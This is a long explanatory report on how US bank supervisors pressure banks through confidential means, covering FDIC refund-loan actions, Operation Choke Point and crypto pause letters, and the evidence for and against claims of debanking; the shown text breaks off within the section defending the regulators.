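# Confidential supervisory pressure beyond its legal purpose, from Operation Choke Point to debanking and the oversight of AI developers

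## How bank supervisors press a bank without issuing an order

Bank supervision is the ongoing official examination of a bank's condition and conduct. Supervisors read loan files, question managers, grade the bank and tell it what to fix. Supervision differs from rulemaking, which agencies do in public, and from enforcement, which usually ends in a published order. Federal law keeps most communication between a US bank and its supervisor confidential, and they settle many of their differences without an order.

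Several agencies supervise banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks and federal savings associations. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervises state-chartered banks that do not belong to the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that do belong, and the holding companies that own banks. State regulators also examine the banks their states charter, so those banks have two supervisors. The OCC and FDIC report in *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) that they supervise 986 and 2,700 institutions, respectively.

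Congress gave supervisors their powers chiefly to keep banks safe and sound and to make them obey the law, including consumer protection law. Under the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, an agency may act against a bank for an "unsafe or unsound practice", which Congress left undefined. Some courts have relied on a description that John Horne, then the chief federal regulator of savings and loans, gave Congress in 1966. He described such a practice as imprudent conduct that could bring abnormal risk or loss to the institution, its shareholders or the insurance funds. The OCC and FDIC have written a narrower test, under which an imprudent practice will count only if it has materially harmed the bank's finances, is likely to do so, or is likely to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The test takes effect on November 2, 2026, according to the law firm Orrick in *OCC and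 FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

Neither test is met merely because officials dislike a bank customer's line of business. A supervisor who objects to a customer has to argue that serving that customer endangers the bank. One argument supervisors have used is reputation risk, the risk that bad publicity harms a bank.

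### The ladder of pressure

An examiner who objects to something at a bank has a range of tools, and FDIC manuals advise that the mild ones will do in many cases. The FDIC Office of Inspector General, in *The FDIC's Role in Operation Choke Point* (2015), set out the sequence. (An inspector general is an auditor and investigator inside an agency who reports to its head and to Congress.)

The mildest form of pressure is a remark, as when an examiner mentions in a meeting that the bank's file on a customer looks thin. Under the new rule, the OCC and FDIC will call such a comment a "supervisory observation" when it points to a weakness too small for formal criticism. The bank may ignore it. Examiners may not demand a plan, track the bank's response, or escalate the observation merely because the bank did nothing. They may still use the facts behind it to support the bank's rating, so ignoring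 it still carries some risk. Only the agency and the bank know of the remark, and it ordinarily contains no finding for the bank to appeal.

Moral suasion goes further. The examiner tries to persuade the bank to change its conduct, before or instead of any enforcement action. The inspector general found that FDIC examiners commonly did this and that the agency had not formally defined it. It can take the form of a conversation, a phone call or a letter, all of them confidential. The auditors urged the FDIC to consider whether a bank has any meaningful remedy when an examiner misuses the technique. That question is still fair, because the FDIC's *Guidelines for Appeals of Material Supervisory Determinations*, adopted in January 2026, start the appeal period on the day the bank receives a written determination, and a phone call does not produce one.

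Written criticism carries more weight. It usually takes the form of a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), which examiners present to the board of directors and the bank must correct. Under the new rule, examiners will need either an actual violation of banking law or an imprudent practice that has caused material financial harm or could reasonably be expected to. This is a weaker standard than the "likely" harm required in an enforcement case. Failure to fix an MRA is not by itself an unsafe practice, so an agency that wants an order must still prove its case. An FDIC-supervised bank can appeal an MRA. Outsiders do not see MRAs, and until August 2026 they could not see the OCC's internal manual on issuing them either, as Jones Day points out in *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026).

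Supervisors may then lower the bank's rating. They grade each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and combine the grades into an overall score called CAMELS, after the initials. They share the score with the bank's directors but not with its depositors. The FDIC generally opens an informal or formal action against a bank rated 3 or worse. The bank can appeal the rating.

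In an informal action, the agency either recommends that the bank's board adopt a resolution or signs a memorandum of understanding with the board. The bank then has written commitments, but the public does not learn of them. An FDIC-supervised bank may appeal the decision to start an informal action and any later finding that it has not complied with the terms.

Only a formal order makes the dispute public. The agency may issue a cease-and-desist order, reach a consent order with the bank, remove an officer or impose a fine, and the law generally requires it to publish the result. The bank can contest a formal action in an administrative proceeding and then in court, where judges sometimes rule against the agency. In 1981 a federal appeals court refused to let a regulator act against Gulf Federal, a savings association, on a theory about loss of public confidence, because the theory "would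 result in open-ended supervision".

Appeals against the confidential steps stay inside the agency. At the FDIC, a bank has 60 days to ask the head of the responsible division for a review, then 30 more to appeal to the Office of Supervisory Appeals. That office opened on August 4, 2026 (Orrick, *FDIC announces Office of Supervisory Appeals is operational*, 2026). The FDIC had created a similar office in 2021 but abolished it the next year before it heard any cases. Panels of three decide appeals without deferring to either side, though the bank carries the burden of proof and the panel may not reach a result that conflicts with FDIC policy. The office's first three reviewing officials all once worked as FDIC examiners, and two of them have also held senior posts at banks (FDIC, 2026).

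### Why a suggestion is usually enough

A bank has no legal duty to act on a supervisor's remark, but its managers expect to deal with the same agency, and often the same examiners, for years. *Why Government Shouldn't Regulate Reputation Risk at Banks*, a Mercatus Center brief critical of the regulators, describes banks as repeat players who treat non-binding guidance as law because an annoyed supervisor may scrutinize them more closely next time. Closer scrutiny is expensive for banks. The OCC cites fees of $150 to $1,200 an hour for the consultants some banks hire to deal with an MRA or an enforcement action, and it expects its new rule to save banks more than $100 million a year just by reducing the number of MRAs. Most of the banks that the FDIC supervised in 2014 had assets of $1 billion or less, small enough for such fees to be a noticeable expense.

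Banks also need regulators' permission for some changes to their business. The FDIC division that examines a bank for safety and soundness also reviews its applications to expand its activities or open new locations, and a merger needs a regulator's approval too. A manager with an application pending therefore has a reason not to dispute a minor issue with the regulator. The new limits on supervisory observations do not cover this source of pressure, since the OCC and FDIC treat the conditions they attach to an approval separately.

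One customer is often worth very little to a bank by comparison. As the Mercatus Center argues, a bank has no strong reason to fight its regulator for a small industry that brings it little business. Unlike other companies, a bank also cannot complain in public when officials pressure it.

Congress foresaw some of this fear and in 1994 required the banking agencies to protect banks against retaliation by examiners when the banks appeal. The FDIC also has an ombudsman who watches for retaliation. Nobody has measured how often banks still comply out of fear. The American Action Forum (2026), a think tank, writes that communications such as MRAs often operate as de facto mandates. The OCC and FDIC accept that negative feedback in an examination may discourage banks from some activities, but the FDIC says it lacks the data to quantify the benefit of reducing this effect. The claim that banks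 routinely comply therefore rests on their incentives, which are hard to dispute, and on the few episodes that investigators have examined.

### What the secrecy covers and why it exists

Banks generally may not disclose what the law calls confidential supervisory information. The Federal Reserve's definition, in the federal regulation *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (eCFR, 2020), covers examination reports, correspondence and "other supervisory communications", which is broad enough to include spoken remarks. It also covers any part of a bank's own documents that would reveal such information. All of it remains the property of the Federal Reserve Board. A bank may share it with its directors and staff, its affiliates, its lawyers and auditors, and contractors who sign an agreement to protect it. It may share some of it with other bank regulators if its Federal Reserve contact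 agrees. Sharing it with almost anyone else requires the consent of the Board's general counsel. When federal and state examiners work together, both regulators own the report, so a bank needs permission from both to disclose it, according to Community Banking Connections' *Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules*.

The agencies enforce confidentiality. *Confidential Supervisory Information* (Smith, 2020) describes a Federal Reserve consent order involving a former bank employee who had apparently given an examination report to the press.

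There are two good reasons for the secrecy. First, it encourages candor. An examiner needs managers to admit which loans are going bad and which controls have failed, and they would admit as little as possible if they expected their admissions to appear in a newspaper or a plaintiff's complaint. Examiners also write more bluntly when only the bank will read the result. Second, secrecy reduces the risk of a bank run. A bank lends out most of the money it takes in and cannot repay every depositor at once, so news of a poor grade could start the withdrawals that the supervisor hopes to prevent. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed after depositors withdrew uninsured money in response to weaknesses in its finances. The FDIC is similarly cautious with its appeal decisions, publishing them only after removing whatever would identify the bank.

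Both reasons are strong when the subject is a weak loan book, but much weaker when it is an examiner's opinion of a lawful customer. Publishing that opinion would not alarm depositors about the bank's solvency, though it might expose the customer's private affairs.

### An invented example

Suppose a state-chartered bank with $500 million in assets is a member of the Federal Reserve System. For eleven years it has kept the accounts of a licensed fireworks dealer who has never missed a payment. The bank also has a pending application to open a new branch. On the last day of an examination, the examiner tells the bank's president in the corridor that he would not want the dealer on his own books. Two months later, the bank closes the dealer's accounts and writes to him that it has made a business decision.

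The president does not know whether the examiner spoke for the Federal Reserve or for himself, or whether keeping the dealer would have delayed the branch. If she wrote a note of the conversation, the secrecy rule covers the note too. She may show it to the bank's lawyer, but she has no written finding to appeal and, since she has already closed the accounts, no reason to try. Her own motives may also be mixed, because the dealer's fees barely covered the cost of monitoring him and she had thought of dropping him before.

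The dealer has only the bank's letter. The bank is not allowed to tell him about the conversation in the corridor, so he cannot know whether it acted on an official's hint, a cost calculation or a new manager's preference.

If the dealer sues the bank, the judge sees a private company using a contract clause that allows it to close an account, and there is no order to review. To learn more, the dealer's lawyer must apply to the Federal Reserve's general counsel, describe the information he wants narrowly and specifically, and show a substantial need for it that outweighs the need for confidentiality. He can hardly describe a conversation that he does not know took place. A court can overrule an agency's claim of privilege, but someone must first give it grounds to look. The dealer does not have the facts a court would need to apply any legal test for coercion.

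When Congress investigates, it can learn more than the court. Its committees can demand documents and question officials, and its members can ask an inspector general to investigate. They did so over Operation Choke Point, a Justice Department initiative against payment fraud that critics accused of driving lawful businesses out of banking. Thirty-one members wrote to the FDIC and the Attorney General in August 2013, after a newspaper report. The FDIC Office of Inspector General interviewed 106 current and former FDIC staff and executives at 19 banks for an audit it published in September 2015. The auditors still could not establish how often FDIC officials had written to banks to question their processing of payments for payday lenders, because the agency kept no central record of such letters. A spoken remark leaves less of a record than a letter, so Congress would probably hear of the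 fireworks dealer only if he and many others made the same complaint, or if the examiner had mentioned him in an email.

People who have studied cases of this kind disagree about what went wrong. Some hold that regulators deliberately used private pressure to push lawful but unpopular businesses out of banking. Others answer that supervisors were policing fraud and poor controls, and that banks closed accounts for commercial reasons. A third group cares less about motives and blames the secret discretion itself, which each new administration can use against whomever it dislikes. Much of the disagreement depends on questions that evidence can at least narrow: who caused the closures, whether the pressure stops once examiners may no longer cite reputation risk, whether punishing banks for closing accounts is the same abuse in reverse, and how far records and outside auditors can restrain officials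 who prefer talking to writing. US tax enforcement and the informal regulation of companies in Japan and China bear on the same questions, as does the prospect that governments will put developers of the most capable AI models under similar confidential oversight.

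## The case that regulators used secret pressure to cut off lawful businesses

Critics charge that bank regulators disliked certain lawful businesses and, without ever issuing a rule that banned them, used examinations, ratings and private conversations to make banks drop them as customers. Republican members of Congress, the businesses themselves and some conservative and libertarian writers have pressed this charge hardest. Sean Duffy, who chaired a House oversight subcommittee, accused FDIC officials in 2016 of "targeting legitimate and legal activities through abusive and unfair regulatory practices", as American Banker reported at the time.

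The critics rely on three episodes, involving tax refund loans, payday lenders and digital assets. The tax refund episode gives the clearest view of such pressure from inside the agency, because investigators examined the files on it much more fully than those on the other two.

### Refund anticipation loans, 2008 to 2012

A refund anticipation loan lets a taxpayer spend a tax refund before it arrives. A tax preparer files the return and arranges the loan, a bank advances the expected refund minus fees and a finance charge, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) later pays the refund directly to the bank. Customers often got their cash the day they filed. Consumer groups called the loans predatory because they were expensive and many borrowers were poor. The loans were legal, and three banks under FDIC supervision offered them. Two of those banks had done so since the 1980s.

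The main account of what happened to those banks is the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Report of Inquiry into the FDIC's Supervisory Approach to Refund Anticipation Loans* (2016), for which investigators reviewed thousands of internal emails and interviewed 25 people. In February 2008, after consumer groups complained about one of the banks, Sheila Bair, then the FDIC's chairman, asked her staff, "Why are we allowing these RALs [refund anticipation loans]?" That summer an FDIC official told the president of another bank, which was considering offering the loans, that the chairman had a "heightened concern" about them, and the bank dropped the idea. George W. Bush was still president, so the episode did not begin as a Democratic administration's policy, although it ended under one.

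On December 30, 2009, Anthony Lowe, the FDIC's regional director in Chicago, asked the first of the three banks for a plan to leave the business. The next day he softened the letter to a request for a meeting. On February 3, 2010, he wrote to the other two, gave them 15 days to produce plans and warned of enforcement if they did not. He wrote that the loans were costly, offered consumers "limited utility" and exposed the banks to legal, reputational and other risks. One of these two banks had never been criticized by FDIC examiners for its loan program. When staff discussed the letters, one asked what the legal basis was for telling the other banks to stop, and a colleague replied that this was "the trickier part."

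The chief executive of the bank with the clean record wrote back within a week to ask what changes would make the loans acceptable, and the FDIC took eight months to answer.

Meanwhile the OCC published guidance on how a national bank should manage such loans. The FDIC's lead examiner for the first bank thought it already met most of the OCC's conditions. Lowe passed this on to a senior official in Washington, who told him, "this doesn't change anything". FDIC staff drafted their own public policy statement in 2010 and again in 2011, but the agency issued neither. According to a colleague's email, Martin Gruenberg, then the vice chairman, preferred to hold back the first draft until the FDIC had taken strong action against one or more of the lenders. He later told the investigators that he did not remember this. The critics attach great weight to the FDIC's choice to send letters to three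 banks instead of publishing a policy. With a published policy, every bank would have known the FDIC's position, and opponents would have had something to attack.

Ratings gave the FDIC's Washington office a stronger way to put pressure on banks. FDIC examiners reviewed two of the banks in the second half of 2010, and in both cases the examiner in charge proposed a better overall rating than the bank received. In one case the examiner proposed a 2 and his superiors changed it to a 3, which was poor enough for the FDIC to open an action against the bank. State regulators who had taken part in that examination would not agree to the change, so the two agencies issued separate reports. Supervisors also edited the text to match the ratings, for example by changing an examiner's description of liquidity from "strong" to "acceptable". The investigators traced the pressure to the Washington office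 and concluded that officials appeared to have decided one of the downgrades before the examination began. One of the examiners told them that his report seemed to have been used to get the bank out of the loans.

A lower rating raises the premium a bank pays for deposit insurance, and it can stop the bank from opening branches or buying failed competitors, which at least one of these banks wanted to do. The loans were losing little money. Two of the banks wrote off no more than 1 percent of them in any year from 2007 to 2010, and the third wrote off less than 1.5 percent.

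The FDIC did gain a better argument in August 2010, when the IRS announced that it would stop telling preparers and banks whether it intended to withhold part of a refund to cover the taxpayer's debts, such as unpaid child support. Lenders had used that information to judge how much of the refund would arrive. Two banks sent the FDIC plans for coping without it. A first internal review suggested that the plans might reduce some of the risk. Washington staff then narrowed the question and asked it again, and the agency rejected both plans. The FDIC's lawyers still thought that an enforcement case carried "high litigation risk".

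On February 14, 2011, FDIC officials met the board of one of the banks. One witness remembered an FDIC lawyer telling the directors that "bombs will drop" if they did not agree to stop, and another remembered him talking of bombers in the air. A colleague of the lawyer who attended told investigators that she had never been so ashamed to work for the FDIC. The directors gave in that night. A supervisor said he had counseled the lawyer about his behavior, but the investigators found no written record of a reprimand. They also found that the agency gave the lawyer an achievement award and $1,350 the following December.

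By then one bank was still holding out. Over the next two days, about 400 examiners made unannounced visits to 250 of the tax preparers that worked with it, in 36 states. The FDIC did this in a year when 92 other banks failed. The inspector general blacked out the banks' names, but The Progressive Accountant's *FDIC Swamps Republic with RAL Charges* identifies the target as Republic Bank. FDIC officials said that they wanted to know whether the preparers were obeying the law and needed a sample that large for statistically valid results. But they had planned similar visits for the other two banks and called them off once those banks agreed to leave the business. The inspector general found that the FDIC used the visits as leverage in negotiations and used the results "for little else".

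Republic appealed its rating, but the FDIC answered that the bank had lost the right to appeal when the agency gave notice of an enforcement action. On March 1, 2011, Republic sued, asking the court to make the FDIC "play by the rules" and adopt any ban on the loans in public. The FDIC sought a $2 million penalty. By April 2012 all three banks had stopped offering the loans. In one settlement, the agency appeared to have offered better ratings and the right to buy failing banks in exchange for a permanent exit from the business. FDIC staff had also told one bank confidential information about another to weaken its bargaining position, although the agency demands secrecy from banks.

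Most of this did not become public for five years. In March 2016 the FDIC Office of Inspector General released only an executive summary because it said the full report contained sensitive information. A fuller version, with names removed, appeared on the House Financial Services Committee's website.

The emails and interviews establish that senior officials chose the result first and looked for grounds afterwards. The Federalist Society's *When Bank Supervision Steps Out of Bounds* concludes that "the facts did not seem to matter", which is a fair description of how officials treated the ratings and the banks' plans. The documents are much weaker evidence of political hostility. Officials thought that the loans were bad for poor customers, and the OCC reached a similar view when it made a bank it supervised give them up in December 2010. According to American Banker, two FDIC executives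 replied to the inspector general that the loans carry heightened risk "by their very nature". Even Bair's role is unclear. In one official's notes of an October 2010 meeting, she offers to support staff who want to drive the banks out with "an impossible standard", but then adds that she does not want this product killed at its current price. A month later she objected to a draft order because it looked like a price control and stopped the loans too abruptly.

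The loans were also the banks' own product, and a supervisor has an obvious interest in what a bank lends and on what terms. A supervisor's interest in the lawful business of a company that merely has an account at the bank is harder to explain, and that was the issue in the next episode.

### Operation Choke Point, 2012 to 2017

In November 2012, lawyers in the Justice Department's Civil Division proposed a new way to fight consumer fraud, which the department called Operation Choke Point. Merchants who fraudulently take money from people's bank accounts need access to the payment system. They usually get it through a payment processor, a company that submits charges to a bank on behalf of many merchants. Fraudulent merchants are numerous and can reopen under new names, but they all need a bank, and banks fear the government. The lawyers reasoned that if the department investigated the banks,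 the banks would look harder at the processors and drop the suspicious merchants.

The case against the program took shape in the House Oversight Committee's *The Department of Justice's "Operation Choke Point"* (2014), which the committee's Republican staff wrote that May after reading 853 pages of internal documents. The staff found that the department's lawyers had predicted in the original proposal that banks would be "sensitive" to the risk of a federal investigation and would "scrutinize immediately" their relationships with payment processors. The plan therefore relied on banks reacting to the threat of a case, whether or not the department brought one.

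The legal basis was a 1989 statute passed after the savings and loan crisis. It allows the Attorney General to seek civil penalties for fraud "affecting a federally insured financial institution", and to subpoena documents and testimony without a judge's approval. Congress mainly wanted to protect banks from people who defraud them, but the department applied the law to banks whose customers might be defrauding others. It reasoned that serving a fraudulent merchant exposes a bank to risks, and that this exposure is enough for the bank to be "affected". Officials conceded in an internal memorandum that the banks under investigation had not suffered any actual losses. The House staff called this interpretation an "end-run" around the statute, though they acknowledged that the memorandum cited one recent court case in support.

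Between February and August 2013, the department issued 60 subpoenas, 20 of them to FDIC-supervised banks. The department told the FDIC Office of Inspector General that it had evidence of potential consumer fraud for each recipient.

The critics connect these subpoenas with a list that the FDIC had published two years earlier, in a summer 2011 article in *Supervisory Insights*, its journal for bankers. The list named categories of merchant associated with "high-risk activity". It included payday lenders, which make small loans that the borrower repays from the next paycheck, coin dealers, and sellers of firearms, ammunition and tobacco, alongside Ponzi schemes, racist materials and drug paraphernalia. The FDIC has defined higher-risk activities as those with complicated or varying legal rules, or with many consumer complaints and returned payments. The House staff objected that the agency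 had not explained why any particular trade was on the list, and that it had grouped licensed businesses with criminals.

On its own, the FDIC's list was advice in a magazine. The House staff argued that Operation Choke Point turned it into "an implicit threat of a federal investigation", because a bank could expect a subpoena for serving a type of merchant on the list. The Justice Department copied the list into subpoenas, which documents a link between the list and the operation. The FDIC withdrew the list in July 2014.

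Two passages in the department's memoranda did it the most damage. In a September 2013 status report, officials wrote that many banks had stopped processing payments for internet payday lenders, which they called "a significant accomplishment". They also recognized that banks might be dropping legitimate lenders, but wrote that this should not change their plans because those lenders could themselves persuade the banks that they were legitimate. The House staff compared this idea to testing for witches by seeing who sinks. Frank Keating, then head of the American Bankers Association, complained that the department was telling bankers "to behave like policemen and judges".

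The remark about an accomplishment looks less bad in context. The banks had told the department that they had found substantial questions about whether the internet lenders' business was legal, and officials were welcoming that discovery. No similar context excuses the passage on legitimate lenders, in which officials foresaw that their investigation might lead banks to drop lawful businesses and decided that this was not their responsibility to solve. In October 2013 they also discussed settlement terms under which a bank would promise not to serve whole categories of business, including payday lenders and credit repair companies. Such a ban is difficult to reconcile with the department's assurances to Congress at the time that it had no interest in discouraging lawful conduct.

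The evidence that the operation caused particular closures is weaker. The House staff quoted letters from four banks that dropped payday lenders or similar businesses, and said the banks had explicitly blamed Operation Choke Point, but none of the quoted passages mentions it. Bank of America referred to "current regulatory trends affecting your industry", and Hancock Bank to "heightened scrutiny" by its regulators. Bank of Hawaii cited the rising expense of serving such customers, and Fifth Third Bank said the industry was outside its risk tolerance. The first two letters support the critics' account reasonably well. The other two could describe a commercial decision, or one that regulators had made inevitable by raising the cost.

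The House staff also described a gun dealer in Miami whose bank dropped his online business in April 2014. Gun dealers were on the FDIC's list, and the bank acted during the operation, but the staff produced no message from an official to that bank. The staff themselves found that the department had focused primarily on payday lending, and the inspector general's 2015 audit found direct FDIC pressure only in connection with payday lenders. The documents therefore strongly support the claim of secret pressure against payday lenders, but for the other trades on the list the claim rests mostly on inference.

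Payday lenders had a longer dispute with the FDIC. The agency tightened its guidance in 2003 and 2005, and by 2006 the few FDIC-supervised banks that made payday loans themselves had stopped. Some officials then used moral suasion to discourage banks from processing payments for payday lenders. In two cases they did so in writing and gave reputation risk as their main reason.

In December 2014 the House Oversight Committee published FDIC emails in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC) Involvement in 'Operation Choke Point'* (2014). According to the report, senior FDIC officials "literally cannot stand payday", and policymakers discussed how to make sure that bankers saw the list of high-risk merchants and would "get the message". One official insisted that the chairman's letters to Congress always mention pornography alongside payday lending, to convey the "unsavory nature" of the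 businesses. The committee concluded that officials had acted out of personal animus.

The inspector general, who read many of the same emails, disagreed about motive. His auditors concluded that the senior officials under scrutiny had done what staff widely understood the agency's top leadership to want. That judgment is milder on the individuals, but it offers payday lenders little reassurance. If examiners knew without being told what their superiors disliked, and acted on it, the pressure required no conspiracy and would leave few written records.

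The Justice Department ended Operation Choke Point under President Trump. In August 2017 the department wrote to the House Judiciary Committee that it would no longer discourage banks from serving lawful industries.

### The payday lenders' suit, the settlement and the outside review

On June 5, 2014, the payday lender Advance America and an industry trade association sued the FDIC and the other federal banking regulators. They claimed that the agencies had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires an agency to follow public procedures when it makes binding rules. They also claimed that the agencies had violated their constitutional right to due process, which generally bars the government from taking away a protected interest without notice and a chance to answer. The lenders argued that regulators had caused them to lose their bank accounts through conversations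 from which they were excluded.

The suit lasted almost five years and ended in a settlement, so the lenders never won a final judgment that the regulators had broken the law. The FDIC had to hand over documents during the suit, and the lenders filed some of them in court when they asked for judgment without a trial.

In the settlement of May 22, 2019, the FDIC acknowledged that "certain employees" had departed from its policies in their treatment of payday lenders. It added that threats, undue pressure and coercion intended to restrict lawful businesses' access to banking "have no place at the FDIC". According to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the agency also restated or promised several policies. Employees must put any recommendation that a bank close an account in writing, senior officials must review it, and it cannot rest solely on reputation risk. Criticism of how a bank manages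 its accounts belongs in the examination report, not in "informal suggestions". The FDIC also promised more training for examiners, with case studies on Operation Choke Point, and provided contact lines for complaints.

The settlement has limits as evidence, although Morgan Lewis called it a clear victory for the lenders. The FDIC admitted that unnamed employees had breached its policy, but did not admit breaking the law. Jelena McWilliams, the chairman who agreed to the settlement, was also a willing defendant. President Trump had appointed her, and in a November 2018 letter she had loosely compared the conduct in question with abuses she had seen as a child in communist Yugoslavia.

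After Republican members of Congress pressed McWilliams to investigate, she also hired the law firm Davis Polk to find out what had happened. *Review of the FDIC Supervisory Approach Toward Banks Servicing "High-Risk List" Merchants* (Wainstein, 2020) is mostly a critique of the inspector general's 2015 audit. The critics have good reason to cite it, because it undermines the audit's most reassuring finding, that pressure on banks over payday lenders was rare.

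Wainstein and two colleagues gave several reasons to doubt that the auditors had found every case. The auditors searched more than 423,000 emails with Outlook's ordinary search function, which Microsoft did not design for work on that scale. The lenders' court filings referred to relevant emails missing from the audit report. Moral suasion mostly happens in conversation, and the FDIC kept few written records of its conversations with banks. The auditors also could not search the agency's memoranda of understanding with banks, where an examiner might have recorded a bank's promise to drop a customer.

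It also mattered that the inspector general conducted an audit, which tests policies and procedures, rather than an investigation, which tests the conduct of individuals. Lowe, the Chicago regional director, told the auditors that a senior official had instructed him and the other regional directors to demand an exit plan from any bank that served payday lenders. The official denied it. The auditors reported both accounts without trying to establish which was true. Such an instruction would have been the closest thing to proof of a policy, and it is still unclear whether the official gave it.

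The reviewers also rejected the suggestion that bankers had simply misread the FDIC's guidance as discouragement, citing "actual evidence of discouragement". They found no written legal analysis inside the agency supporting its efforts to suppress lawful payday lending.

None of this proves that the pressure was widespread. Davis Polk's lawyers interviewed no examiners or bankers, and the inspector general's office withheld most of the audit documents they requested. The lawyers said the record left them with "an unclear understanding" of FDIC policy and that they could not rule out more cases. Any estimate of how many banks received such warnings, from a handful to hundreds, is a guess.

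### Digital assets, 2022 to 2023

Critics call the third episode Operation Choke Point 2.0. It concerns digital assets, chiefly cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and stablecoins, which are tokens that their issuers promise to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. After an investigation in which members sent more than 20 letters and held two hearings, Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee (2025) accused the banking agencies and the Securities and Exchange Commission of "a largescale, coordinated effort" to keep the digital asset industry out of the financial system.

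In April 2022 the FDIC told the banks it supervises to notify it if they were engaged in crypto-related activities or considering them. It then secretly sent pause letters to about 24 institutions, asking them to delay their plans until it had time to review them. It also asked for written answers to dozens of questions and for large quantities of documents, and in some cases it required an in-person visit to "assess the safety and soundness, consumer protection, and financial stability implications" of the activity.

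The agency did give reasons. It said customers might misunderstand the bank's role in a crypto transaction or the risks of the product, mistake the product for an ordinary deposit, or believe that federal deposit insurance covered it. A deposit insurer could be expected to have these concerns.

The critics object mainly to what happened after the banks replied. Travis Hill, the FDIC's acting chairman when it released the correspondence, said that banks faced repeated requests for more information and "multi-month periods of silence as institutions waited for responses", and that others were told to pause, suspend or refrain from expanding all their crypto or blockchain activity. In the end, he said, "the vast majority of banks simply stopped trying". Paul Grewal, the chief legal officer of Coinbase, the largest US crypto exchange, testified that officials had used delay "to essentially exhaust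 the firm into submission".

An official who wants to stop a bank's plans without forbidding them can use a pause with no end date. A refusal would need reasons, which the bank could contest. A pause has the same effect, and the official can truthfully say that he has not made a decision. The letters were confidential, so Coinbase sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain them. On February 5, 2025, two weeks into President Trump's second term, the FDIC published a large set of the documents.

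The other agencies mostly acted in the open. In 2021 the OCC told national banks that they needed its written non-objection before they began certain digital asset activities. In August 2022 the Federal Reserve asked the banks it supervises to notify it of such activities. A year later it required non-objection for work with stablecoins and set up a special supervision program. In January 2023 the three banking agencies issued a joint statement that listed the risks of crypto assets and said they would review banks' proposals carefully and cautiously. The statement also said that banks were "neither prohibited nor discouraged" from serving customers of any particular class or type. Later that month the Federal Reserve Board said that issuing tokens on open, public networks was "highly likely to be inconsistent with safe and sound banking practices".

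The FDIC had already used the joint statement's reassuring phrase, "neither prohibited nor discouraged", in January 2015, when it was trying to calm the dispute over Operation Choke Point. The phrase reappeared while the FDIC was privately asking banks to pause. To a critic, this shows that a general policy statement means little to a bank with a letter from its own supervisor. The House staff say that the mixture of warning and reassurance left banks "in limbo", and that many decided to avoid digital assets altogether.

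The published correspondence and Hill's account of it are good evidence that the FDIC asked banks to hold back and that many waited for months. The House staff infer that the agencies coordinated from the sequence of announcements, White House statements calling for vigorous enforcement, and internal documents suggesting that the FDIC stopped taking part in joint work on crypto policy by May 2022. They cite those documents as "on file" with the committee, so outsiders cannot check them, and a withdrawal from joint work could equally be evidence against coordination. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, said in a statement from the OCC (2025) that the staff report "confirms what many have long suspected". He heads one of the agencies that the report criticizes, but under a new administration that had already reversed the policy, and he offered no new evidence in the part of his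 statement that endorsed the findings.

The claim that the letters led banks to close crypto companies' accounts is also an inference. The risks that the FDIC listed are mostly those of a bank that offers crypto products to its own depositors, and have little to do with a crypto company that wants an account to pay its staff. A bank might well conclude from a pause letter that its supervisor disliked the whole industry and close such accounts to be safe, but someone would still have to show that banks did this. The House staff's figure of "at least 30 entities and individuals" who lost banking services rests on an interview that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave to the podcaster Joe Rogan.

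In June 2023, a bank gave Anchorage Digital, which holds digital assets for institutions, thirty days' notice that it would close the company's account, saying it was not comfortable with the transactions of Anchorage's crypto clients. Anchorage's chief executive, Nathan McCauley, testified to the Senate that the company had been a customer of the bank for more than two years and used the account for payroll and other everyday expenses. The bank did not mention a regulator in its explanation, but confidentiality rules would have barred it from repeating anything an examiner had told it.

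## The case that supervisors did their job and banks made their own choices

Defenders of the regulators see no need to look for official pressure behind an explanation like the one Anchorage's bank gave. They argue that the government had a serious fraud to stop, that examiners mostly did not interfere with banks that had unpopular customers, and that banks often close accounts for their own reasons.

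### Fraudulent debits and the banks that processed them

Defenders of Operation Choke Point believe its goal was to stop fraud, as the Justice Department said. The House Oversight Committee claimed in *DOJ's Operation Choke Point Secretly Pressured Banks to Cut Ties* (2014) that the operation's "true goal" was to target industries the administration found objectionable.

A merchant who wants to debit a customer's bank account needs the account number, the bank's routing number and the customer's authorization. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Money Penalties* (2014), filed against Four Oaks Bank of North Carolina, describes what happens when the merchant uses a payment processor. The merchant sends the debit instruction to the processor, which passes it to its own bank. That bank enters it into the Automated Clearing House, the electronic network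 that carries direct debits and payroll deposits between US banks. The customer's bank takes the money from the customer's account and sends it to the processor's bank. The processor takes a fee, pays the merchant and also pays its bank a fee. Because the processor holds the account in its own name, the bank may never deal with the merchant.

This arrangement suits a dishonest merchant, who can lure people into giving their account numbers by offering a government grant, a medical discount card or a payday loan, and then charge them for things they never agreed to buy. The department acknowledged that these products are not fraudulent in themselves.

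When customers notice such a charge and complain, their bank returns the debit. Banks also return debits when an account is empty or closed, so a few returns prove nothing. But merchants whose customers have agreed to pay do not usually have a large share of their debits returned, so a persistently high rate is a warning that a merchant may lack permission. Each victim sees only his own loss, while the processor's bank can see the returns from every victim and can cut off the processor. This is the main reason for holding the bank responsible if it ignores the returns.

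Four Oaks had about $812 million in assets when the department sued it in January 2014. It had signed a five-year agreement with a Texas processor in July 2009. According to the complaint, the bank let the processor send its debits straight to the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta and planned to check the activity weekly at first, then monthly. One executive who recognized the risk wrote, "If we can get comfortable, it would be some nice revenue." The processor originated more than 9.8 million debits worth more than $2.4 billion and paid the bank more than $850,000.

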